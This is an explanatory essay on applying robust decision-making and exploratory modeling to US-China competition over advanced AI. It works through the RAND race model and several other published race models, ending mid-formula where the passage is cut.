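# Robust decision-making and exploratory modeling for AI competition

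## Why one equilibrium model cannot settle AI competition policy

Robust decision-making (RDM) is a procedure for choosing policies when nobody can forecast their results with confidence. Analysts test each policy in many possible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and use those failures to improve it. They do this through exploratory modeling, which means running a model many times under different assumptions to learn what follows from each, without treating any run as a prediction. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in California, developed both methods decades ago. Their use on competition in artificial intelligence is recent and still mostly at the proposal stage.

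AI competition here means the competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to develop advanced AI first. Each government has to decide how fast to go and how much care to take, and its best choice depends on what its rival does. Researchers usually study this problem with a race model, a formal model of competing actors who choose how fast and how carefully to develop advanced AI. The modeler specifies who the actors are, what each can do and what each outcome is worth to them (their payoffs), then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Policy analysts like equilibria because they show which choices self-interested actors could settle on. But an equilibrium is only as reliable as the payoffs the modeler assumes, and for AI those payoffs are guesses.

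### A race model from RAND

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) presents a race model with so few parts that it is easy to see what each one does. Two countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. It can hold, developing AI at the baseline pace with risk mitigation, or accelerate, developing it faster with less mitigation. (The paper's term for holding is "Baseline".) The model assumes that AGI does arrive and that exactly one country gets there first.

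Four inputs fix the payoffs:

- A is the value of getting to AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting the technology after the other country has developed it.
- x is the chance that a country that holds wins against one that accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5. When both countries make the same choice, each wins half the time.
- c is the shared cost of the added catastrophic risk, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI, and conflict between great powers. Both countries bear c in full if either one accelerates, whoever wins.

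Each expected payoff is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. The game is symmetric, so listing Country 1's payoffs is enough.

| Choices | Country 1's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries hold | 0.5A + 0.5B |
| Country 1 accelerates, Country 2 holds | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| Country 1 holds, Country 2 accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Both countries accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

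Suppose Country 1 expects its rival to hold. Holding pays 0.5A + 0.5B and accelerating pays (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtract the first from the second and the difference is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The part before the cost is the expected gain from accelerating, so call it g:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

g is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating, multiplied by the gap between first and second prize. If its rival holds, a country does better by accelerating when g is greater than c.

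Now suppose Country 1 expects its rival to accelerate. Country 1 then bears the shared cost c whatever it does, so accelerating is better by g. Since g is always positive under the model's assumptions, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too.

Together, the two comparisons show that the model describes different games depending on whether g or c is larger. If g exceeds c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium, yet both end up worse off than if both had held. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c exceeds g, the game becomes a coordination game. Mutual acceleration and mutual holding are then both equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual holding.

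### Opposite advice from the same model

Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, in arbitrary units. Then g = 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one country's payoff for two values of the shared cost.

| | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates, its rival holds | 66 | 56 |
| This country holds, its rival accelerates | 34 | 24 |
| Both countries accelerate | 50 | 40 |

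At c = 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. An adviser to either government should recommend accelerating, and should not trust a rival's promise to hold unless something changes the payoffs. At c = 20 a country that is sure its rival will hold earns 60 by holding and 56 by accelerating, so the adviser should recommend seeking an agreement that both countries hold, and keeping it.

An inspection budget can look essential or useless depending on the value of c, which the model does not supply. Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification methods that let each country show the other that it is holding. At c = 20, such methods could decide the outcome. At c = 10, in the one-shot game, they have no effect by themselves, because a government that knows for certain that its rival is holding still gains 6 by accelerating. Deterring it would take a penalty of more than 6.

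A country that knew c exceeds g still could not choose on that basis alone, because a coordination game has two equilibria and its definition does not determine which one will occur. The better choice depends on how likely the country thinks its rival is to hold. With the payoffs above, holding is better only if that probability is greater than g/c, which at c = 20 is 16/20, or 80 percent. A government that puts the probability at 70 percent should accelerate, even though it would prefer that both hold.

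Like the cost c, a cautious country's chance of winning, x, can reverse the advice. If c stays at 10 and x rises from 0.3 to 0.4, g falls from 16 to 8, and the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game.

Nobody has measured any of these inputs. No race to AGI has been completed, so there is no record of how often the cautious side wins, and Abraham and colleagues leave all four as symbols. The closest their report comes to a value is a range of estimates, cited from other work, that put AI's economic rewards as high as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. The model requires the difference between coming first and coming second for one country, measured on the same scale as a shared catastrophe, so these estimates give neither A nor B.

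The model's algebra yields a condition rather than a recommendation. Abraham and colleagues present the model as a neutral way to lay out a policy debate, and they list eleven assumptions that later work could change. A reader would be mistaken to fill in one set of numbers, find the equilibrium and call the result a policy.

Assigning a probability to each value of c and taking the average replaces the disagreement about c with a disagreement about its probabilities, which no data exist to settle either. If c is either 10 or 20, a 60 percent chance of the higher value makes the average exactly 16, equal to g. An analyst who puts that chance at 50 percent gets a prisoner's dilemma, and one who puts it at 70 percent gets a coordination game.

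### Deep uncertainty

This condition is called deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of its outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and all three apply to AI competition.

Researchers disagree about the model itself, even within RAND. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth in his game, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Abraham and colleagues' model does not include sabotage as a choice, so no values of A, B, x and c could produce that result. Relying on Root's model instead of theirs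 would shift a government's attention from the pace of development to the security of its own laboratories.

The probabilities in the model are x and any chances of disaster included in c. A and c also depend on values, because to set them a government must measure national advantage and a catastrophe shared with its rival on one scale. Two officials could agree on every probability and still disagree about how to weigh these outcomes, and evidence could not show either of them to be wrong.

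*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), also from RAND, argues that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about empirical facts, theoretical models or normative values. The distinction matters because more data might help two experts agree on x but would do little to resolve a dispute over whether the game should include sabotage. The paper likewise advises using forecasts to structure a set of scenarios rather than optimising around a point estimate.

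### Models that predict and models that explore

*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), by RAND researcher Steven Bankes, explains how models can be useful even when no one can say which is right, as with models of the AI race. It distinguishes two uses of models that people often confuse. One is to combine what is known about a system into a model that predicts how the system will behave. The other is to run computational experiments that help people reason about a system whose workings remain seriously uncertain. These uses call for different ways of building a model and reading its output.

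*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, an earlier RAND note (Bankes, 1992), explains the thinking behind the distinction at more length. Bankes asked why some very large computer models had succeeded and others had failed. Experiments could check the predictions of successful models such as simulations of nuclear explosions and digital wind tunnels. These models were huge and used fairly primitive tools, so neither size nor software quality explained the difference. Policy models often lack that check because nobody can run the experiment, the historical record is too thin, the theory is immature, the starting conditions are guesswork, or small errors in the inputs grow into large errors in the results. His example was a third world war, which combat modelers cannot repeat to test their predictions. Models of an AI race between great powers cannot be tested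 that way either.

When a model cannot be tested, making it more realistic is a tempting but inadequate substitute. Bankes described a fictional combat simulation that included every relevant detail. The program ran to several million lines of code and needed hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its owners could run only a few cases, and the project eventually collapsed. He concluded that "no amount of detail can provide validation, only the illusion of realism." The obvious repair for the RAND race model, adding companies, chips, spies and elections until it looks like the world, has the same problem because each addition brings more inputs that nobody has measured.

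In exploratory modeling, each run is an experiment that shows what a set of assumptions implies. The analyst then looks for conclusions that hold despite the unknowns. The RAND model supports at least one such conclusion. Because x cannot fall below zero, g cannot exceed half of A − B, which is 40 when A = 100 and B = 20. So if the shared cost is above 40, mutual holding is stable for every possible value of x. This result is more useful to a policymaker than the equilibrium at x = 0.3, because it holds even if analysts disagree completely about x.

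But such a conclusion holds only across the inputs of one model. In the one-shot game, the best reply to an accelerating rival is always to accelerate, but this depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger. If it adds more than g to each country's loss, holding becomes the best reply. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version of the game, countries earn interim returns until AGI arrives, and mutual holding can be stable even when g exceeds c, as long as the interim returns from holding are high enough. An exploration would miss both results if it varied the numbers but kept the same race structure, meaning who plays, in what order, with what information, and how speed, safety and victory are linked.

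Algebra is enough to find these things in a model with four inputs, but with several models and dozens of inputs, a computer has to search for them. Bankes was clear that even then the product of the study is an argument for one policy over another, not the computer's output. A reader can inspect that argument without taking the program on trust.

### How robust decision-making works

RDM turns exploration into a decision procedure. Analysts and decision-makers first agree on the policies to compare, the goals, the unknowns, and the models that connect them. They then build an ensemble of futures, each of which combines a race structure with a value for every input. They run every policy in every future and record how it does, often as regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best available policy would have done in that future. They then use a statistical search called scenario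 discovery to find a few simple conditions that describe the futures in which a policy fails. In the example, accelerating might do badly when c is high and the rival would otherwise have held. The decision-makers judge how seriously to take those conditions and change the policy, perhaps by adding a step that they will take only if a warning sign appears. Then they test the new version. They repeat this process until further rounds no longer improve the choice or the time for deciding runs out.

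RDM differs from ordinary decision analysis in its order of work. In ordinary decision analysis, analysts first get everyone to agree on probabilities and then calculate the best option. In RDM, they discuss probabilities late, and only for the futures in which the choice of policy makes a difference. A team that would never agree on a distribution for c may find it easier to agree on whether c could plausibly be above 16.

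Lempert and colleagues presented the method as a way to plan for the very long term. They asked which actions today would serve long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring. They proposed considering hundreds to millions of scenarios, looking for strategies that do reasonably well across them (a standard with several competing formal versions), adapting those strategies as information comes in, and having people and computers explore the results together. They stress this division of labour because people are good at spotting patterns and inventing options but can also talk themselves into demonstrably false arguments, while a computer can search for counterexamples to a favourite idea without prejudice.

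Their test case was global sustainable development, and a group of RAND experts stood in for the opposing sides of the public debate. None of the fixed strategies they tried proved robust, and they then turned to strategies that change course as events unfold. A decade later, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) presented RDM in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* as a general alternative to planning around a best-estimate future. Water agencies and climate planners have since used it regularly.

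### What has reached AI policy so far

There is far less work on AI, and most of it consists of recommendations. In 2021, *AI under great uncertainty* recommended adaptive policymaking and related tools to policymakers. A two-article series, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, followed on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk publish. The first article, *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, makes the general case for exploratory over predictive modeling. The second, *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), which also appeared on the related site LessWrong, extends the method to AI governance.

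The opening article overstates its case when it calls expected-utility reasoning "virtually useless" under deep uncertainty. In the example above, expected values gave the 60 percent break-even point, which a decision-maker would want to know, but they couldn't show whether the true value was above or below it.

Other forum writers have wanted to build tools. *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, by Jonas, Echo and colleagues, announced a sandbox for simulating policy. A project proposal posted on both forums in 2026 called for an open model that could generate tens of thousands of futures for AI think tanks to test their plans against. Its author reported seeing no computational exploratory modeling in AI governance.

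That statement needs a qualification as of December 2026. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) describes a model of how AI and political conflict affect research funding. It reports running the model at 5,000 points, varying 35 parameters and two starting conditions together, to test whether patterns found in a few chosen scenarios still shaped the model's behaviour. This is exploratory modeling, and AI is part of its subject, but it does not model a race between states. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) is less closely related. It uses generative AI to simulate policy interventions in bulk, on the grounds that the work would otherwise cost too much.

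*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) also recommends RDM to government planners for deciding which emergency capabilities to fund, and warns that governments without such a method will tend to react to whichever risk is currently salient. An alternative is to write a small set of scenarios by hand. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, has five, based on two key variables. Five scenarios are easier to discuss in a meeting than 5,000 model runs, but they cannot show where between the scenarios a policy stops working.

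So far, no published study of competition between states appears to have run alternative policies through a set of AI race models over wide ranges of inputs and reported where each policy fails.

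## Framing the decision: policies, goals and unknowns

An RDM study starts with a list of everything that bears on the decision, and no number of model runs will repair a bad list. Lempert, Popper and Bankes sort the list into four categories, which they call XLRM. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, applies the scheme to US security planning:

- X, uncertainties: factors outside the decision-maker's control that may affect whether a policy works.
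- L, policy levers: actions the decision-maker can take, alone or in combination.
- R, relationships: the ways in which levers and uncertainties together produce outcomes, usually written as a model.
- M, measures: the outcomes by which the decision-maker judges a policy, with the level of each that counts as acceptable.

As Popper points out, whether a factor is a policy option or an uncertainty depends on which policymakers are deciding. The US government sets its own export controls on chips, for example, but the Chinese government has to treat them as an uncertainty. The decision-maker here is the US government, which has to choose how to compete with China over advanced AI.

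In the RAND model, with the United States as Country 1, L is the choice between hold and accelerate. X contains A, B, x, c and China's choice. R is the payoff table, and M is a single number, the expected payoff. A real study needs more in every category.

That includes R, because experts disagree about cause and effect. Popper gives the example of two former US ambassadors to the United Nations, John Bolton and Samantha Power, who could read the same evidence and recommend different policies. A study can include both views as separate models. Where no formal model exists, as in much of diplomacy, Popper suggests asking experts for their causal claims and writing them down as statements that analysts can vary and test.

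### Five levers

The baseline for comparison is hold. The candidate levers are:

- **Accelerate:** the United States develops advanced AI faster than the baseline pace, with less risk mitigation.
- **Restrict the rival's chips:** the United States uses export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- **Sabotage, or the threat of it:** the United States damages Chinese AI projects, or threatens to, for instance through cyberattacks on data centres.
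- **Verified mutual pause:** both countries stop developing AI beyond an agreed level, and each can check that the other has stopped.
- **Invest in security and resilience:** the United States protects its AI systems from theft and strengthens its defences against AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

A policy is a combination of levers. Five levers that are each on or off give 32 combinations. Removing the eight that both accelerate and pause leaves 24 policies, which is still more than most public debates consider.

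Washington controls some of these levers only loosely. Private companies own the leading American laboratories, so the government can accelerate mainly through tax credits, research grants, permits and its own purchases. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, make this point in an essay for the journal *Foreign Affairs*. (Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems in the US government.)

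Chip controls are already in use, but their strictness changes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that Washington has repeatedly loosened them, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Washington then tightened them just before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Researchers therefore have to specify how strict a control they are testing.

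Sabotage has serious advocates, at least as a threat. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written by proponents, argues that if China were about to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme.

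A pause needs China's consent, and diplomacy has not come close to producing one. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes Trump as opposed to international rules. States may also refuse the monitoring needed to verify a pause. Despite these obstacles, a pause can stay on the list of policies. The chance that China would agree to a pause and keep to it is an uncertainty, so it belongs under X, where analysts can vary it.

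### Measures and thresholds

Four measures cover most of what US officials say they care about: the risk of catastrophe from AI misuse or loss of control, the country's position relative to China, the risk of war, and economic benefit. Combining them into one score hides conflicts between them. For example, sabotage might reduce the risk of catastrophe by stopping a reckless Chinese project, but raise the risk of war. The RAND model includes both dangers in c, so the two effects could cancel out and sabotage would appear to make no difference.

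Rendall and colleagues separate the dangers for a similar reason. They argue that racing could lead to being overtaken, to war or to loss of control of the AI, and they trace these outcomes to different causes. War becomes more likely when states automate nuclear decisions or misjudge the balance of power. Loss of control becomes more likely when competition takes time and money away from safety research. Because the causes differ, a policy that addresses one may do nothing about the other.

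Relative position may need to be split into several goals. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five separate contests between the United States and China, including the race to AGI, the use of AI in national security and its spread through the economy, and judges the US lead to be much less secure in the others than in the race to AGI. The time horizon also matters. The interviewee in a Harvard Kennedy School interview said that US policy had slowed leading Chinese laboratories but might harm American interests in the long run.

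In the running example, with A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10, each payoff is an expected prize minus a shared cost. The prize combines relative position with economic benefit, and the cost combines catastrophe with war. Separating these outcomes would let analysts assess each one.

| Choices | Expected prize for the US | Shared cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| US accelerates, China holds | 76 | 10 | 66 |
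| US holds, China accelerates | 44 | 10 | 34 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 10 | 50 |

Accelerating has the higher payoff whatever China does. But suppose officials would accept no prize below 50 and no shared cost above 5. Accelerating meets the prize threshold but fails the cost threshold, whether China holds or accelerates. Holding meets both thresholds if China holds and fails both if China accelerates. Neither policy meets both thresholds in both cases, which is a reason to look for a third.

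If officials relax the cost threshold from 5 to 12, accelerating passes in every row and the search ends. They may have good reasons to accept a cost of 12, but if they choose that number after seeing the table, nobody can tell whether it reflects what they can tolerate or the policy they already preferred. A study should therefore record its thresholds before the first run and report any later change.

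Thresholds also differ between governments. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials in Beijing who want AI used throughout the economy in forms the state can monitor and steer. An analyst working for them would probably add state control as a fifth measure and rank adoption above the performance of the best model. A European analyst might care more about avoiding dependence on either superpower than about which one leads, a concern that *Beyond the Race* (Green European Journal, 2026) treats as central to Europe's choices. A policy that secures a wide American lead could therefore meet Washington's threshold but not Europe's.

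An AI company would frame the problem in yet another way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* calls the leading laboratories powerful geopolitical actors in their own right. A company's analyst would presumably measure its position against other companies, including American ones. Sullivan and Feldman observe that some US laboratories would like to build their largest training sites overseas, where rules are looser and energy is cheaper. That might benefit a company economically while weakening US control over the technology.

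### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman offer a useful starting point for the uncertainties by sorting futures according to three questions. The first is whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or be "bounded and jagged", meaning that it reaches limits for a time and remains uneven across tasks. The second is whether rivals will find it easy or hard to copy a breakthrough. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on adopting and copying what others invent. Two answers to each question give eight worlds, and the priorities for Washington differ among them.

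| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main US priorities in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Races | Reach the frontier first, tighten chip controls to the limit, try for mutual restraint |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Does not race | Protect the lead and pace development so that safety keeps up |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Races | Build resilience and race defensively |
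| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Does not race | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Races | Fund long-term research and spread AI early at home and abroad |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Does not race | Turn a comfortable lead into safe, widely shared benefits |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Races | Spread American systems abroad before Chinese ones |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Does not race | Make American and allied systems the default infrastructure |

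How far to take chip controls depends heavily on the answers. In World 1, the essay supports taking them as far as the government can enforce them, but in World 7 they achieve less and could even damage the effort to spread American systems.

The three questions correspond roughly to inputs of the RAND model. The pace of progress affects the size of the prizes and the danger. Ease of catching up mainly affects B, because a country that can quickly copy a breakthrough loses less by coming second. If B rises from 20 to 60 while A stays at 100 and x at 0.3, g falls from 16 to 8. At c = 10, this turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The third question is about the rival's choice between hold and accelerate.

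None of the three questions corresponds directly to c. Sullivan and Feldman say that a distinction between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence might become a new axis once superintelligence is within reach. A study of racing should include an axis for the danger from the start, because the advice in the RAND model depends on whether c is above or below g.

The essay also departs from RDM by telling policymakers to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy there first, and then hedge against the worst of the others. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, goes further. He divides analysts into those who expect AGI soon, those who expect AI to spread sector by sector, and those who suspect a bubble, and wants near-term US strategy to align with one of the three. In RDM, analysts put off that choice until they know which policies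 depend on it.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The third axis is the most disputed. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Spending appears to support him. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in a single year. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and that much of the lobbying behind the idea of an AI race comes from the US technology industry.

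But low spending is ambiguous evidence, because a country that wanted to race but could not buy enough chips would also spend less. Chinese companies also do not always share the priorities that Chan attributes to policymakers. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. jacquesthibs reports that leaders of Chinese laboratories now speak openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that these companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

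Part of the dispute is about what "racing" means. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) notes that Washington briefings regularly cite China's plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. A government could pursue that goal through factories and exports without trying to build superintelligence. It could also do both. *China is betting on spreading AI* (Choyleva, 2026) argues that China is showing it can pursue frontier AI while deploying AI widely.

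On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese state is not leading a race to superintelligence. But this evidence is mostly speeches, plans and budgets, which would not reveal a secret programme and could be out of date within months. A study should therefore include futures with and without such a race.

### Two ways to get the frame wrong

A common error is to leave out a policy lever that would have outperformed the ones studied. At c = 10, if a study includes only holding and accelerating, both countries accelerate and get 50 each. Adding a verified pause with a penalty of 8 for breaking it reduces the payoff for cheating while the rival holds from 66 to 58. If both countries keep the pause, each gets 60, which is 10 more than under mutual acceleration. The pause could still collapse, because mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium until the penalty exceeds 16. Analysts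 who left the pause out of the study could not have found it by testing more values of c.

Compromise policies are especially easy to miss. Popper compares four courses of action across a range of odds that a stressful scenario will occur. One of them, perhaps a hybrid of two others, is rarely the best but is second best across most of that range. He observes that an analyst who looked for an optimum, or used only two or three scenarios, would probably have dropped it.

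Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) found that the main methods for planning under deep uncertainty specify what a frame must contain but give little guidance on how to produce one efficiently. They used a language model to draft frames for two environmental and energy problems, partly to find perspectives that people might overlook, and got acceptable results after a few rounds of human correction. Both problems were hypothetical and much simpler than competition between states, so the technique is better suited to suggesting items missing from a frame than to deciding what the frame should include.

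The other error is to treat a disputed claim as fact. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the belief that the United States and China were in a race to AGI became the basis of strategy in Washington. In the RAND model, that belief means China is certain to accelerate, so accelerating is better for the United States by g, whatever the value of c. An analyst could run the model with a million values of c, find that accelerating is better every time, and mistake the result for robustness. Assuming that China is certain to hold is no safer, because it excludes every future in which holding leaves the United States behind.

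China's choice may also depend on what the United States does. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative becomes widely accepted, and Sullivan and Feldman expect it to start racing almost immediately if the United States reaches superintelligence first. China's initial intentions therefore belong under X, while its reaction to each US policy belongs under R. That reaction is a response rule, meaning an assumption about how the rival changes its behaviour in response to a policy.

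## Building a set of structurally different race models

An analyst who ran the RAND model with a million combinations of A, B, x and c would still test only one race structure, in which two identical countries each choose once. Abraham and colleagues suggest that in a real race, one country might see the other's choice before making its own, the two might value the prizes differently, or each might know things about its own programme that the other does not.

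*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a model's structure can matter. It keeps the payoffs of an existing race game among many developers and changes only who competes with whom. The results were almost the same whether every developer competed with every other or only with four neighbours on a grid. But when a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe development fell across almost the whole range of inputs, and so did the need for regulation. An analyst who assumed even connections and varied only the numerical inputs would have recommended regulation in many cases where the uneven network made it unnecessary.

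The remedy is to run several models that make different assumptions about how a race works. Five published models differ enough to make a useful starting set alongside the RAND model.

### A contest in cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that most later work on AI races cites. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e, between 0 and 1,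 measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives:

s = μ/(en)

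The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as μ rises, because cutting corners then matters less relative to skill.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1.

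| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

The most surprising conclusion of "Racing to the Precipice" is that information makes the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, but its safety level is only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. A team with a rival close behind takes large risks only because it knows the rival is there.

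This is compatible with the emphasis that Abraham and colleagues place on verification, because verification shows whether a rival is holding, while the dangerous information in the safety contest is how capable the rival is. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre would probably learn both, so a study of verified pauses needs both models.

### A race in which developers copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who race in pairs over many rounds. In each round a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs more and is slower. An UNSAFE developer moves v times as fast as a SAFE one, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains, and may lose a round's income if someone discovers it is playing UNSAFE. The chance of a setback is r for a developer that always plays UNSAFE, and smaller for one that does so only some of the time.

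Each developer in this model follows one of three strategies rather than calculating an equilibrium: always play SAFE, always play UNSAFE, or play SAFE in the first round and then copy the opponent's previous move. Developers tend to switch to the strategies of those who are doing better, with occasional errors, and the model's output is how often each strategy prevails in the long run.

When the final prize is close and far larger than the income from each round, two thresholds describe the result. Two SAFE developers finish together and split the prize. Two UNSAFE developers also split it, but they finish v times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − r. Averaged over time, they earn v(1 − r) times as much as the SAFE pair. So everyone does better under universal safety when:

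r > 1 − 1/v

Imitation needs a higher risk before it favours safety, because an UNSAFE developer who meets a SAFE one takes the whole prize. Adding that temptation moves the threshold to:

r > 1 − 1/(3v)

If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. In the range between them, developers would be better off if all of them were SAFE, but they drift towards UNSAFE. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and see a need to enforce safety only there. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety without being made to, and below 33 percent, enforcement would hold back innovation that is worth its risk.

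If the final prize is a long way off, the income from each round matters more and SAFE strategies usually prevail. There is still a dilemma zone, but now developers are too cautious in it, and Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking. So a regulator needs to know roughly how long the race will last before it can tell whether to encourage risk-taking or discourage it.

Cimpeanu and colleagues placed this game on networks. It suits companies better than governments, since the United States and China have too few peers for copying to work as it does in a population of 100. The basic version also assumes that a setback affects only one competitor, though Han and colleagues report that their results for a short race still hold when competitors share the setback.

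### A pause between unequal states

The countries in the RAND model start from equal positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of two states a head start and examines when stopping the development of superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. Each state either pauses, which is assumed to be completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that state wins (a figure taken from expert surveys).

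The frontrunner's lead is Δ. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is given by a logistic curve:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

P is one half when the states are level and approaches 1 as the lead grows. A small σ makes even a slight lead decisive. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula it determines how much luck affects who wins. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so in this model one of them always builds superintelligence.

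A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control of the AI costs both states K, which can be greater than 1. (The paper writes this cost as C.) A state's decision then depends on q, its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the paper's general formulas reduce to two conditions:

- A state pauses if its rival pauses when K is at least 5.18q − 1.
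- A state pauses even if its rival races when K is at least 19.73q − 1.

The next table gives the cost at which each state would start to pause.

| | Either state, no lead | Frontrunner, lead of 0.2 | Laggard, lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if its rival pauses | 1.6 | any cost | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Combining the two states' decisions gives four strategic worlds. In Preemption, the only equilibrium is a race. In Trust, both racing and pausing are equilibria, as in the RAND coordination game. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

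If losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good (K = 3), two evenly matched states are in Trust and could agree to pause. If one of them has a lead of 0.2, they move to Subversion. The lead lets the frontrunner be cautious, but it gives the laggard more to gain from racing.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest if it thinks losing control would be harmful enough, and that this condition is easier to meet when winning brings less advantage. They argue from polls, expert statements and new safety institutes that governments increasingly see the harm as severe. This argument is less convincing than the mathematics because most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and a government sacrifices much less by signing a declaration about catastrophic risk than by giving up a lead.

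### Deploying before the rival does

In all of these models except Han's, either the catastrophe has a fixed size or a bigger one makes restraint easier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion. In its model, two countries are already racing, and each must decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, the AGI is safe and produces a value V, of which the other country receives a share S. With probability 1 − π, it causes a catastrophe and each country loses D.

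- Payoff from deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Payoff from following: SπV − (1 − π)D

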